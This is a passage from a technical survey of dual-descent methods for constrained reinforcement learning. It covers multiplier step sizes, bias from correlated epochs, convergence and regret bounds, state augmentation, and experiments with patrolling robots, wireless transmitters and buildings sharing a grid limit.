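A fast multiplier keeps the machine's policy closer to its limit. If the multiplier is $r$ times as fast as the policy, the quantity $r(p-0.3)^2 + (\lambda-1)^2$ stays constant along each solution that doesn't reach an edge. With $r = 100$, a multiplier that swings between 0.5 and 1.5 moves $p$ only between 0.25 and 0.35. But a fast multiplier also makes the oscillation harder to damp. With the entropy reward at $\tau = 0.1$, each cycle near the resting point is 79 percent smaller than the last for $r = 1$, but only 14 percent smaller for $r = 100$. The oscillation disappears altogether only if $r$ is below about 0.06.

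According to Baelde, Borkar noted that the policy and the multiplier could swap update speeds, but later work kept the multiplier's updates slowest. The later theorems therefore do not cover the default settings.

Baelde's own analysis concerns environments that change periodically, such as advertising auctions whose traffic rises and falls every day. It uses a linear approximation near an optimum where the constraint is active. In all three implementations, the policy update uses a critic's estimate of the cost, while the multiplier update uses the measured cost. When conditions change, the estimate lags behind the measured cost. If the mismatch between them varies at about twice the natural frequency of the policy and multiplier, the oscillation of the policy and multiplier can grow, much as a swing goes higher when its rider pumps at the right moments. The mismatch that the pair can tolerate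 shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{r}$.

Using the critic's estimate for both updates removes this source of growth, but the average then misses its target by the critic's bias. The accounting inequality explains why. A multiplier that adds up estimates keeps the average of the estimates at the threshold, not the average of the rewards that the agent collected. (Engineers can also add controllers that damp the oscillation.)

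### Constant and decreasing steps

Convergence proofs usually let the step sizes shrink, whereas the accounting inequality so far has assumed a constant step. With step size $\eta_k$ in epoch $k$, each update gives

$$-g_{i,k} \le \frac{\lambda_{i,k+1} - \lambda_{i,k}}{\eta_k}.$$

When we add these inequalities up, the multipliers in between no longer cancel, because each appears over two different step sizes. Collecting the terms that belong to each multiplier, a step known as summation by parts, gives

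$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}(-g_{i,k}) \;\le\; \frac{\lambda_{i,K}}{\eta_{K-1}} - \frac{\lambda_{i,0}}{\eta_0} - \sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\lambda_{i,k}\left(\frac{1}{\eta_k} - \frac{1}{\eta_{k-1}}\right).$$

If the step sizes never increase, every bracket in the last sum is at least zero. Dropping the subtracted terms can then only raise the right-hand side, so the average shortfall satisfies

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}(-g_{i,k}) \;\le\; \frac{\lambda_{i,K}}{K\,\eta_{K-1}}.$$

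If the $k$-th step size is $k^{-a}$, the bound is $\lambda_{i,K}\,K^{a-1}$. When the multipliers stay bounded, this approaches zero as $K$ grows for every $a$ below 1, though slowly when $a$ is close to 1. After a million epochs, the bound is $0.001\,\lambda_{i,K}$ for $a = 0.5$ and about $0.25\,\lambda_{i,K}$ for $a = 0.9$.

For $a = 1$ the bound is $\lambda_{i,K}$, which needn't shrink. The constraint can then fail, as it does for the robot that charges for 10 steps, works for 100, charges for 1,000 and so on. If its threshold is 0.5 and its epochs last one step, each long period of work raises the multiplier by about $0.5\ln 10 \approx 1.15$, and the next period of charging lowers it by about the same amount. The multiplier stays bounded, but the running share of charging keeps falling far below the threshold.

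Convergence of the multipliers is enough to exclude this. For $a = 1$ every bracket equals 1, and keeping the subtracted terms gives

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}(-g_{i,k}) \;\le\; \lambda_{i,K} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\lambda_{i,k}.$$

The right-hand side is the latest multiplier minus the average of the earlier ones. If the multipliers converge, this average converges to the same limit, so the difference tends to zero.

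With a maximising policy and unbiased epochs, the multipliers do converge. Expanding the squared distance to a minimiser $\lambda^\star$ of the dual function gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|\lambda_{k+1}-\lambda^\star\|^2 \mid \text{past}\big] \le \|\lambda_k-\lambda^\star\|^2 - 2\eta_k\big(d(\lambda_k)-D^\star\big) + \eta_k^2 mB^2.$$

On average, the distance can increase only through the last terms, whose sum is finite. By a standard theorem on such sequences, the distance converges with probability one, and the sum of $\eta_k(d(\lambda_k) - D^\star)$ is finite. Since the step sizes add up to infinity, $d(\lambda_k)$ keeps coming arbitrarily close to $D^\star$, and the multipliers therefore converge to a minimiser. For a learned policy, this argument fails at the middle term, because the surpluses of a policy that isn't a maximiser may not form a subgradient.

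Shrinking steps also remove the loss of up to $\eta m B^2/2$ in the main reward that a constant step allows. In return, the agent reacts more and more slowly. The maximising machine, starting at $\lambda = 0$, illustrates this. The last column assumes that the reward for work doubles after a million steps:

| Step size at step $k$ | Steps of work before the first idling | Steps of work in a row after the change |
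|---|---|---|
| $0.1$ | 15 | about 14 |
| $0.1/\sqrt{k}$ | 62 | about 14,300 |
| $0.1/k$ | about 900,000 | about 1.6 trillion |

All three rules meet the energy limit in the long run, but the third has no practical value here.

### Expected and sampled multiplier updates

Some proofs avoid sampling noise by analysing multipliers that move by the expected surplus. Jeong, Ko and Hong (2026), in *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?*, study a mobile network in which each base station has an energy budget and each user has a limit on switches between stations. In one of their methods, the multipliers change after each of $K$ training episodes, with a step size of $\beta/\sqrt{K}$. They assume the Slater condition and that each policy's Lagrangian is within a fixed error of the maximum. The multipliers then stay below a constant $\mu_{\max}$ that doesn't depend on $K$, and the accounting inequality bounds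 the average expected violation by

$$\frac{\mu_{\max}}{K \cdot \beta/\sqrt{K}} = \frac{\mu_{\max}}{\beta\sqrt{K}}.$$

The algorithm that they run uses measured violations. As Jeong and colleagues state, their theorem doesn't explicitly cover the noise in these measurements.

The noise affects the bound $\mu_{\max}$, because the proof relies on expected violations. Once the multipliers are large, the sum of these violations, weighted by the multipliers, is negative, so the next update can hardly lengthen the multiplier vector. A measured violation can still be positive by chance. If the agent whose constraint reward is $+1$ or $-1$ at random, with a threshold of 0, receives $+1$ with probability 0.6, its expected surplus is 0.2. A multiplier that starts at zero and follows this expected surplus stays at zero, whereas the sampled multiplier eventually passes any level, because the cut-off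 discards chance surpluses when the multiplier is at zero but keeps chance shortfalls.

A bound on expected violations also does not directly constrain the rewards collected in one run. Both gaps can close if the measured violations are unbiased given the whole past. The drift argument for constant steps covers sampled updates, and a policy within a fixed error $\varepsilon$ of the maximum adds only $2\eta\varepsilon$ to the drift. The multipliers divided by $K$ still tend to zero, so the realised averages meet their thresholds with probability one.

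This repair requires the error to stay within a fixed bound, which is hard to meet. For the robot that always turns left, the best policy earns 2 per round and the current one earns 1, so the error in the Lagrangian equals the multiplier and exceeds any fixed bound once the multiplier grows large enough. Jeong and colleagues' training method also discounts future rewards, although the theorem concerns an undiscounted average. The theorem assumes that the resulting error is bounded but doesn't establish how large it is.

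## What do correlated samples, imperfect policies and finite time cost?

The proof that dual descent meets the constraint thresholds with probability one assumes that each epoch gives unbiased estimates of the long-run averages and that the policy maximises the weighted reward exactly. Neither assumption holds in practice, because each epoch starts in the state where the last policy left the agent, and training stops before the policy reaches the maximum.

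### Why an epoch average is biased

Suppose that under its current policy the security robot goes to its charger with probability 0.01 in each step of patrolling and leaves it with probability 0.09 in each step of charging. Its long-run share of charging is 10 percent. But if an epoch begins with the robot at the charger, its chance of being there $t$ steps later is $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.9^t$. The initial deviation of 0.9 shrinks by a factor of 0.9 per step, and the epoch's average retains a fraction

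$$\frac{1}{T_0}\sum_{t=0}^{T_0-1} 0.9^t = \frac{1-0.9^{T_0}}{0.1\,T_0}$$

of it. The same fraction applies when the robot starts away from the charger, with an initial deviation of $-0.1$:

| Epoch length | Share of the deviation left in the average | Expected charging, starting at the charger | Expected charging, starting on patrol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 69% | 3.5% |
| 100 | 10% | 19% | 9% |
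| 1,000 | 1% | 10.9% | 9.9% |

The deviation itself disappears exponentially fast, but its effect on the average shrinks only like $1/T_0$, because the early steps stay in the average.

The mixing time measures how quickly the effect of the starting state fades. It is the number of steps after which, from any starting state, the probability of being in any given set of states is within 1/4 of its long-run value. For this robot it is 13 steps. Aggarwal, Mondal and Bai (2024), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Average Reward Objective*, assume an ergodic process, in which the agent keeps visiting every state under every policy and does not move through them in a fixed cycle. Under this assumption, the distance between the state distribution and the long-run distribution shrinks at least geometrically, as it does for the robot.

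The bias can be small even when the mixing time is long. In the monitoring problem, an agent that alternates between $R_0$ and $R_1$ has an infinite mixing time, because where it starts determines where it is at every later step. Yet the number of steps it spends in $R_1$ during an epoch differs from half the epoch's length by at most half a step.

A better measure is the bias span, the largest difference in total expected reward that the starting state can make. For the robot, starting at the charger instead of on patrol adds $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$ steps of charging. Yu, Baek and Lee use a lemma for policies whose long-run average is the same from every state. Such a policy's expected total over $T_0$ steps differs from $T_0$ times its long-run average by at most the span. The bias of an epoch average is therefore at most the span divided by $T_0$.

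### An example where bias breaks the guarantee

If both thresholds in the monitoring problem are raised from one third to 0.4, the agent can still meet them by rarely switching between the two outer regions and spending nearly half its time in each. Once both multipliers are well above 1, its policy is to go to the outer region with the higher multiplier and stay there. But if it updates the multipliers after every step, each step in a region lowers that region's multiplier and raises the other, so the other soon becomes higher and the agent leaves.

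If ties favour $R_1$, the agent repeats the same eight steps forever: three in $R_1$, one in $R_0$, three in $R_2$ and one in $R_0$. It spends 37.5 percent of its time in each outer region and misses both thresholds by 2.5 percentage points, while both multipliers grow without bound. A smaller step size doesn't help, because it shrinks all the changes to the multipliers equally and the agent's choice depends only on which multiplier is higher.

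With epochs of ten steps, the agent switches regions at most once per epoch and spends one step in $R_0$ each time. While the multipliers are high, it therefore spends at least 45 percent of its time in each outer region on average. The multipliers then fall, and the agent meets both thresholds in the long run.

### How much bias the guarantee tolerates

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues have a second theorem that drops the assumption of unbiased epochs. In its place they make two others:

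- Long enough epochs: for any $\varepsilon > 0$ and $\beta > 0$, there is an epoch length that brings the expected epoch averages of the constraint rewards within $\varepsilon$ of their long-run values, and that of the weighted reward within $\beta$.
- Growth of the dual function: outside some bounded region of multipliers, $(g+v)\cdot(\lambda-\lambda^\star) \ge \eta B^2/2$ for every subgradient $g$ and every error vector $v$ of length at most $\varepsilon$.

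The growth condition means that when the multipliers are far from their best values, the update still points back towards those values despite an error of size $\varepsilon$. The theorem's conclusion about the thresholds is unchanged, and the bound on the main reward becomes $P^\star - \eta B^2/2 - \beta$.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues interpret the growth condition as requiring more than linear growth. But the Slater condition already implies it whenever $\varepsilon < C$. By the definition of a subgradient,

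$$g\cdot(\lambda-\lambda^\star) \;\ge\; d(\lambda) - D^\star \;\ge\; C\|\lambda\|_1 + V_0(\pi^\dagger) - P^\star,$$

so the left-hand side grows at least at rate $C$, while the error can subtract at most $\varepsilon\|\lambda-\lambda^\star\|$. For the machine that works or idles, the dual function is a straight line of slope 0.3 above $\lambda = 1$, and the condition holds for every $\varepsilon$ below 0.3.

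The part of the first assumption about $\beta$ is more of a problem, because the weighted reward contains the multipliers and its bias grows with them. No fixed epoch length can keep that bias below a fixed $\beta$ unless the multipliers are known to stay within some range. The proof also relies on tightness, which isn't enough for a statement about whole runs.

The drift argument gives a simpler condition. Suppose that, given the whole past, each constraint's expected sampled surplus is within $\varepsilon$ of the long-run surplus of the current policy. The bias can then lower $\lambda_k\cdot\mathbb{E}[g_k \mid \text{past}]$ by at most $\varepsilon\|\lambda_k\|_1$, and the drift is at most

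$$\eta^2 mB^2 + 2\eta R - 2\eta\,(C-\varepsilon)\,\|\lambda_k\|_1 .$$

If $\varepsilon$ is below the Slater margin $C$, the drift is still negative for large multipliers, and the earlier proof works with $C-\varepsilon$ in place of $C$. (At $\varepsilon = C$ the drift still has a constant upper bound, which is enough for the thresholds, but the multipliers may keep growing.)

Together with the lemma on the bias span, this means that epochs are long enough if they exceed the span divided by the margin $C$. With a span of 10 and a margin of 0.1, more than 100 steps is enough. In the monitoring problem with thresholds of 0.4, the margin is just under 0.1. The span is 2, because an agent that starts in $R_2$ loses two steps on its way to $R_1$. The condition therefore gives an epoch length of slightly more than 20 steps, although ten were enough. This estimate is conservative because it includes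 the two steps lost in $R_1$ but not the extra step the agent spends in $R_2$.

Despite the tolerance $\varepsilon$, the agent meets its thresholds exactly in the long run, not just to within $\varepsilon$, because the accounting inequality contains the rewards the agent collected, even if they were unrepresentative of its policy. Bias can cause a violation only if it makes the multipliers grow in proportion to time. Longer epochs don't correct for a faulty sensor, however, because the multiplier is then updated with the wrong rewards.

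Bias does cost main reward. Suppose the epoch averages of $r_0$ are also within $\varepsilon$ of their long-run values. Repeating the earlier calculation gives

$$\liminf_{K\to\infty}\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{KT_0}\sum_{t=0}^{KT_0-1} r_0(s_t,a_t)\right] \ge P^\star - \frac{\eta mB^2}{2} - \varepsilon\left(1 + \frac{R+\eta mB^2/2}{C-\varepsilon}\right).$$

The fraction in the last term bounds the long-run average of the sum of the multipliers. For a system with several states and the same constants as the machine ($C = 0.3$, $R = 1$, $B = 0.7$, $\eta = 0.1$ and one constraint), the lost reward is at most about 0.07 when the bias is 0.01 and at most 0.64 when the bias is 0.1.

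No epoch length is long enough for the one-way door, because the bias there never shrinks.

### Policies that fall short of the maximum

A trained policy usually earns less weighted reward than the best one. The size of the shortfall matters less than how it depends on the multipliers. Suppose the policy in epoch $k$ satisfies

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi_k,\lambda_k) \;\ge\; d(\lambda_k) - e_0 - e_1\|\lambda_k\|_1$$

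for some constants $e_0$ and $e_1$. The same calculation shows that the drift is negative once

$$\|\lambda_k\|_1 > \frac{R + e_0 + \eta mB^2/2}{C - \varepsilon - e_1},$$

provided that $\varepsilon + e_1 < C$.

The agent still meets its long-run thresholds however large the fixed part $e_0$ is. With the machine's constants and no bias, $e_0 = 0.5$ raises the level at which the bound turns negative from about 3.4 to 5.1, so the agent may build up a larger shortfall before the multipliers correct it. Its long-run reward may also be lower by up to 0.5.

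The growing part $e_1$ comes from errors in the constraint rewards, which the multipliers magnify. If a trained robot charges 5 percentage points less than the best policy however high its multiplier is, then $e_1 = 0.05$. The robot can still reach its threshold with a margin of 0.1, but not with a margin of 0.04. In the earlier example of the robot that always turns left, the margin is 0.5 and $e_1$ is 1, so no multiplier is large enough to correct it. Training to a fixed percentage of the weighted reward also allows this kind of error, because the permitted error grows with the multipliers.

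A policy that lags behind the multipliers mainly adds to the fixed part. Suppose the agent uses a policy that maximized the Lagrangian at most $n$ epochs ago. Each multiplier has moved by at most $n\eta B$ since then, and moving one multiplier by one unit changes the Lagrangian of any policy by at most $B$. The current policy's Lagrangian is therefore at most $2n\eta mB^2$ below the maximum.

In Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' primal-dual run on the monitoring problem, the policy switched about 8,000 epochs late, and this bound is about 36. That is far larger than the main reward, which is between 0 and 1, but it doesn't grow with the multipliers. If no delay were ever longer, the long-run averages would still meet their thresholds. The argument fails if the policy gets stuck at a local optimum, because the delay then never ends.

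### Long epochs slow the multipliers down

For a run of $T$ steps, learning theorists measure the accumulated violation and the regret, which is the total reward lost compared with earning $P^\star$ in every step. Long epochs reduce bias but leave time for fewer updates, which affects both totals.

If the multipliers stay near a fixed level, the accounting inequality limits the total shortfall to order $T_0/\eta$. The constant step size can reduce total reward by an amount of order $\eta T$. Choosing $\eta = \sqrt{T_0/T}$ makes both losses of order $\sqrt{T_0T}$. Ignoring constants, over a million steps each loss is 1,000 (0.001 per step) with one-step epochs and 10,000 (0.01 per step) with 100-step epochs.

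Xu, Ganesh and colleagues (2025), in *Global Convergence for Average Reward Constrained MDPs with Primal-Dual Actor Critic Algorithm*, reduce bias without taking a long average every time. Their multi-level Monte Carlo estimator draws a random whole number $J$, equal to $j$ with probability $2^{-j}$, and collects $2^J$ successive samples. Let $X_j$ be the average of the first $2^j$ samples. The estimate is

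$$X_0 + 2^J\,(X_J - X_{J-1}).$$

If $2^J$ exceeds a set maximum, the algorithm takes only one sample and uses $X_0$. With a maximum of 1,024, the estimate's expected value is

$$\mathbb{E}X_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{10} 2^{-j}\,2^{j}\,\big(\mathbb{E}X_j-\mathbb{E}X_{j-1}\big) = \mathbb{E}X_{10}.$$

The estimate therefore has the same bias as an average over 1,024 samples but needs only about ten samples on average. It is noisier, though, because the algorithm occasionally multiplies a difference by as much as 1,024.

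Xu and colleagues use these estimates in a primal-dual natural actor-critic method, which learns a linear critic, a policy and one multiplier. The method works in rounds. In each round it refines its estimates and then updates the policy and the multiplier once, both with step size $1/\sqrt{T}$. If the designer knows the mixing time, a round can have a fixed length of about the mixing time squared, up to logarithmic factors. Up to the same factors, the average loss of reward and the average violation are then at most of order

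$$\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{bias}}} + \sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{app}}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{T}}.$$

The first term reflects the limits of the policy class and the second reflects those of the critic. Neither shrinks with more data. For example, a mean squared critic error of 0.0001 keeps the violation bound from falling below a value on the order of 0.01.

If the mixing time is unknown, the last term becomes $1/T^{0.5-a}$ for a constant $a$ that the designer chooses, and the run must be longer than about the mixing time to the power $2/a$. For a mixing time of 13, this means about 800 million steps with $a = 0.25$ and $2\times10^{22}$ with $a = 0.1$. A small $a$ can therefore bring the rate close to the better one in theory, but the run it requires can be impractically long.

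The $1/\sqrt{T}$ rate is still a large improvement over the bounds for general policy classes in Aggarwal and colleagues' 2024 monograph. Those totals are of order $T^{4/5}$, or about 0.06 per step after a million steps, compared with 0.001 per step when the total is of order $\sqrt{T}$.

But the assumptions are strong. Xu and colleagues assume an ergodic process, which excludes the monitoring problem, because an agent that stays in $R_1$ never visits the other regions. Their cap on the multiplier depends on the Slater margin, so the designer must know a lower bound on it. They also assume that every direction in the policy's parameter space changes the action probabilities by at least a minimum amount. If the machine works with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, the relevant quantity is $p(1-p)$, which goes to zero as the machine approaches always working or always idling.

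Their multiplier update uses an estimate of the policy's long-run surplus rather than adding up all the rewards collected. The theorem therefore bounds the expected average violation of the policies held during the run, not the violation that occurs in the run itself. The comparison in Yu, Bae and Lee lists a 2026 result by Satheesh and Aggarwal with the same rate for unichain processes and the same limitation.

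### Rates for weakly communicating processes

Yu, Baek and Lee do bound the realised totals, assuming only that the process is weakly communicating. Their algorithm plans over episodes of $T_0 = T^{1/3}$ steps and updates the multiplier after each one, so the $\sqrt{T_0T}$ term equals $T^{2/3}$. Planning only to the end of an episode adds a term proportional to the bias span in each of the $T^{2/3}$ episodes, which gives a total of the same order. With high probability, both the regret and the accumulated violation are of order $T^{2/3}$ up to logarithmic factors.

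The algorithm caps the multiplier at $2/C$, so the accounting inequality no longer holds. The proof controls the violation in another way. It shows that

$$\text{regret} + \lambda \times \text{violation} \le \Delta \quad\text{for every } \lambda \text{ between } 0 \text{ and } 2/C,$$

where $\Delta$ is of order $T^{2/3}$. Strong duality then limits how much reward an agent can gain by breaking the constraint. Apart from random errors of order $\sqrt{T}$, the gain is at most $\lambda^\star$ per unit of violation, and $\lambda^\star$ is at most $1/C$. Taking $\lambda = 2/C$ in the inequality charges each unit at least $1/C$ more than the agent can gain from it. The total violation is therefore at most about $C$ times $\Delta$ plus the random errors.

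The theorem covers problems whose rewards and transition probabilities are linear in a known list of features. An optimal stationary policy must exist, which rules out the example of two rooms with a two-way door. The designer must also know the Slater margin and the bias spans of such a policy.

For problems small enough for a table of states and actions, the later algorithm by Yu, Bae and Lee reduces both totals to order $\sqrt{T}$, the best possible up to logarithmic factors. It adds the accumulated violation $z$ to the state and charges a penalty on it. The penalty is zero for a surplus, quadratic for a shortfall up to $\sqrt{T}$, and linear with slope $2/C$ beyond that. In the quadratic part, one more unit of shortfall costs

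$$\frac{2}{C\sqrt{T}}\, z .$$

This is the multiplier of a dual descent that updates at every step with step size $2/(C\sqrt{T})$. Unlike in ordinary dual descent, the agent plans with $z$ as part of its state, so it accounts for how its actions will change the penalty. The reward function stays fixed, whereas each update of an ordinary multiplier changes the reward and therefore the value of each state. $z$ also records surpluses, which the cut-off at zero would discard.

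In a simulation of 32,000 steps, this algorithm had less regret and less constraint violation than the earlier one. Its running time is polynomial but grows as $T^{5/2}$, where $T$ is the number of steps. For a million steps, that factor is $10^{15}$, before accounting for the number of states and actions.

### Relaxed and strict feasibility

Regret counts every mistake made during learning. Mistakes in a simulator do no harm, so when the agent can practise in one, the relevant measure is the number of samples it needs to find a good policy. Wei, Li and Yang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, distinguish two standards for such a policy. Both allow its average reward to fall up to $\varepsilon$ below the best. Relaxed feasibility also lets it miss the constraint threshold by up to $\varepsilon$, while strict feasibility allows no violation.

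Let $S$ and $A$ be the numbers of states and actions, let $h$ bound the bias spans, and let $b$ bound the expected time before the agent reaches the states that it keeps visiting. Up to logarithmic factors, the algorithm by Wei and colleagues needs

$$\frac{SA(b+h)}{\varepsilon^2} \;\text{ samples for relaxed and }\; \frac{SA(b+h)}{\varepsilon^2C^2} \;\text{ for strict feasibility.}$$

With 100 states, 5 actions, $b+h = 20$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, these formulas give 100 million samples for the relaxed standard and 10 billion for the strict standard with a margin of 0.1.

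The extra factor arises because the algorithm must aim slightly above the true threshold to meet it despite estimation errors. Raising the threshold by $x$ can reduce the reward by up to about $x/C$, because the optimal multiplier can be of order $1/C$. To lose no more than $\varepsilon$, the algorithm must keep $x$, and therefore its estimation errors, to about $\varepsilon C$. Sampling errors shrink like one over the square root of the number of samples, so the algorithm needs about $1/(\varepsilon C)^2$ samples. Wei and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid the factor $1/C^2$ in the worst case. Their upper bounds also require a condition on how much the discounted returns vary.

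Even strict feasibility holds only in expectation, because the algorithm runs dual descent on an estimated model and returns a mixture policy. By this standard, the single coin flip at the one-way door is strictly feasible, although half of all runs violate the constraint.

### What the bounds say about a single run

The results differ in what they bound as well as in their rates. The table leaves out constants, logarithmic factors and the approximation errors in Xu and colleagues' result:

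| Result | Setting | Structural assumption | What the result bounds | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, known mixing time | General policy classes | Ergodic | Expected average loss and violation of the policies used | $T^{-1/2}$ |
| Xu and colleagues, unknown mixing time | General policy classes | Ergodic | The same | $T^{-1/2+a}$ |
| Yu, Baek and Lee | Linear | Weakly communicating | Realised regret and violation, with high probability | $T^{2/3}$ in total |
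| Yu, Bae and Lee | Table | Weakly communicating | Realised regret and violation, with high probability | $T^{1/2}$ in total |
| Wei and colleagues, relaxed | Table, with simulator | Bounds $b$ and $h$ | Expected averages of the returned mixture, with high probability over the samples | $SA(b+h)/\varepsilon^2$ samples |
| Wei and colleagues, strict | Table, with simulator | Bounds $b$ and $h$, known margin | The same | $SA(b+h)/(\varepsilon^2C^2)$ samples |

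All the violation bounds for learning runs count soft violation.

A bound on an expectation leaves single runs free to fail, as with the coin flip at the one-way door.

A high-probability bound applies to single runs, but only for a fixed length $T$ and a fixed chance of failure. With a failure chance of 1 percent, one run in a hundred may violate the constraint by any amount. Letting $T$ go to infinity doesn't make the bound hold with probability one. The episode lengths and step sizes depend on $T$, so each $T$ gives a different algorithm, and the failure chance stays at 1 percent.

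Restarting the algorithm can close this gap. The agent runs Yu, Baek and Lee's algorithm in blocks of 1, 2, 3 and so on steps, with a failure chance of order $1/n^2$ in block $n$. These chances have a finite sum, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma only finitely many blocks fail, with probability one. After $N$ blocks the agent has taken about $N^2/2$ steps, and the successful blocks have added a violation of order at most $N^{5/3}$. An unfinished block adds at most about $N$ more. The average violation therefore tends to zero or below on almost every run. The restarts slow learning, and the bound on the total violation rises from order $T^{2/3}$ to order $T^{5/6}$.

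## How is the method built and run, and what have experiments shown?

Dual descent needs a policy that maximises the weighted reward for whatever multipliers the update produces. Training a new policy after every epoch would take far too long, so Calvo-Fullana and colleagues use state augmentation. They give the policy the current multipliers as an input alongside the state, and train it once for the whole range of multipliers.

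### Training and execution

The training phase repeats three steps:

1. Draw a state and a set of multipliers at random.
2. Form the weighted reward for those multipliers.
3. Improve the policy $\pi(s, \lambda)$ on that reward with any standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

The update rule plays no part in training. It comes in only during execution, when the policy no longer changes:

1. Start with all multipliers at zero.
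2. Act for $T_0$ steps with $\pi(s_t, \lambda_k)$.
3. Update the multipliers from the rewards collected, and return to step 2.

For the security robot, one trained network would contain both the policy that patrols at $\lambda = 0.5$ and the policy that charges at $\lambda = 2$, and the multiplier would select between them.

Training doesn't require the thresholds either, because they shift the reward of every action by the same amount. An operator who wants the robot to charge 15 percent of the time instead of 10 only has to change $c_1$ in the multiplier update. The policy doesn't need retraining as long as its training covered the multipliers that arise under the new threshold.

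The updates must continue in deployment because, with fixed multipliers, the network behaves like one ordinary policy, and in the monitoring problem every such policy that training is likely to produce neglects a region. The update is also the only part of the running system that contains the thresholds, so if the operator switches it off, nothing responds to a shortfall. Running the update takes little computation, but the operator must be able to measure every constraint reward in deployment.

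### Four regions and one-step epochs

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues tested the two phases on a larger monitoring task. An agent moves around a square containing four regions and must spend at least 20, 15, 10 and 5 percent of its time in them, respectively. The task has no main reward. They trained the policy for 1,000,000 iterations on rollouts of 20 steps, then ran it 100 times for 200,000 steps each, with $\eta = 0.01$. Every run met all four thresholds.

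The thresholds are loose, since they add up to only 50 percent. If travel took no time, the agent could exceed each one by 12.5 percentage points. The average times were well above the requirements. The experiment also has no main reward, so it can't test the bound on lost reward.

It also does not test the theorem under the theorem's assumptions, because the epochs lasted one step, which is far too short to give unbiased estimates of the long-run surplus. Suppose the first region has by far the highest multiplier and the agent is still on its way there. Its policy is to go to the region and stay, which gives a long-run surplus of $1 - 0.2 = 0.8$. But until the agent arrives, each step gives a sampled surplus of $-0.2$, which is too low by 1.

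In the monitoring problem with thresholds of 0.4, one-step epochs made the agent leave each region too soon. The short training rollouts may have prevented this here. Over 20 steps, staying in region A yields $20\lambda_A$, while a five-step trip to region B yields $15\lambda_B$. The trip therefore yields more reward only if $\lambda_B$ is more than a third higher than $\lambda_A$. As the multipliers grow, $\lambda_B$ takes longer to exceed $\lambda_A$ by a third, so the agent stays longer in each region and spends less of its time travelling.

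### Two robots that share four zones

*Multi-agent assignment via state augmented reinforcement learning* (Agorio, Van Alen and colleagues, 2024) simulates two robots patrolling a 10-by-10-metre area with four zones. Each zone must have at least one robot in it 30 percent of the time. These requirements add up to 120 percent, so a single robot can't meet them.

Each robot has its own policy, which receives the robot's position and the multipliers but not the other robot's position. The robots learn to divide the work because they train together, with the same random multipliers in each episode. For example, when the multipliers are 5, 2.5, 0 and 5, the two robots head for different zones, although both zones with a multiplier of 5 are worth the same.

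During execution, each robot keeps its own copy of the multipliers. It records which zones it has visited and exchanges records with the other robot when they come within 2.5 metres. In a 200,000-step run with 1,000-step epochs, the robots were in range only 30 percent of the time but still met all four thresholds in the long run.

Agorio and colleagues prove that the thresholds are met with probability one, but their theorem assumes that messages can always get through. It also requires the thresholds to add up to at most the number of robots minus one, which is 1 here, and they add up to 1.2. This second mismatch doesn't invalidate the proof, which only needs the sum of all thresholds but one to stay within that limit, and any three of the four add up to 0.9.

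### Wireless transmitters that start with good multipliers

The guarantee concerns the long run, but a wireless network may have only seconds before conditions change. *Fast State-Augmented Learning for Wireless Resource Allocation with Dual Variable Regression* (Uslu, NaderiAlizadeh and colleagues, 2025) studies a network in which 100 transmitters choose their power to maximise the total data rate. Each transmitter serves one receiver, which must get at least 1 bit per second per hertz on average, and each receiver has its own multiplier. The policy is a graph neural network, which operates on nodes and the links between them, here the users and the interference among them.

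The standard run lasts 200 steps of 10 milliseconds, so epochs of 5 steps allow only 40 multiplier updates. By the accounting inequality, the average shortfall can be as large as $(\lambda_K - \lambda_0)/(\eta K)$, where the denominator is 8 for $\eta = 0.2$. If a receiver's multiplier has to climb from 0 to 4, the receiver's average rate may fall short by 0.5, half the required rate.

Uslu and colleagues reduce this early shortfall by training a second neural network to predict good starting multipliers. They run the trained policy with multiplier updates on many example networks, average each multiplier over time, and train the second neural network to predict these averages. The dual function is convex, so its value at the average multipliers is no higher than its average value during the run.

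They also change how the training multipliers are chosen. Earlier work drew them uniformly from a fixed range. Every second pass through the training data, they instead freeze the policy, run the multiplier updates and store the multipliers that occur. Later training draws from this store, so it uses the multipliers the policy will receive.

The experiments compared the method using learned starting values with the same method started at zero, an older version that used uniform training multipliers, and two rules that involve no learning. One rule always transmits at full power, and the other, ITLinQ, selects transmitters that interfere little with each other. All the learned policies gave the worst-served receivers much better rates than the two rules, with a slightly lower total rate. Learned starting values roughly halved the time until the worst-served 1 and 5 percent of receivers came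 close to the minimum rate. The older version reduced the total rate noticeably more.

The transmitters use the same kind of switching as the agent in the monitoring problem. Two neighbours that interfere with each other take turns at high power. A calculation shows why an average of their policies would be much worse. Suppose that at full power each signal, and the interference it causes, is 100 times as strong as the noise. Taking turns gives each receiver an average of

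$$\tfrac12\log_2(1+100) \approx 3.3,$$

but if both transmit at half power all the time, each gets only

$$\log_2\!\Big(1+\frac{50}{1+50}\Big) \approx 0.99,$$

which is below the minimum.

Uslu and colleagues tested this by fixing the multipliers at the values that gave the smallest maximum constraint violation, fixing them at their averages, or fixing the transmit powers at their averages. None of these did as well as continued updates, even though the run had started from nearly optimal multipliers.

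### One power limit for many buildings

*Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson, 2026) applies the method to buildings with solar panels and batteries. Each building decides how much power to take from the grid and may postpone some of its demand. The buildings minimise their energy costs, while their total grid use must average at most 27 percent of peak demand. Each building must also eventually meet all of its own demand.

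The grid limit has one multiplier, and each building keeps a copy of it. After every step, a building raises its copy if it used more than an equal share of the limit and lowers it if it used less. Then, in the consensus step, it moves its copy slightly towards the average of its neighbours' copies.

Without consensus, the update turns the common limit into a separate limit for each building. In the test with seven buildings, two had twice the demand of the others, so an equal share was too little for them. Their multipliers rose to the cap of 15 and stayed there. Total grid use stayed within the limit only because the buildings postponed more and more demand. With consensus, the same trained policies met both requirements.

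The comparison with a central controller, which updates one multiplier from the total use of all buildings, covered ten runs of 3,000 steps:

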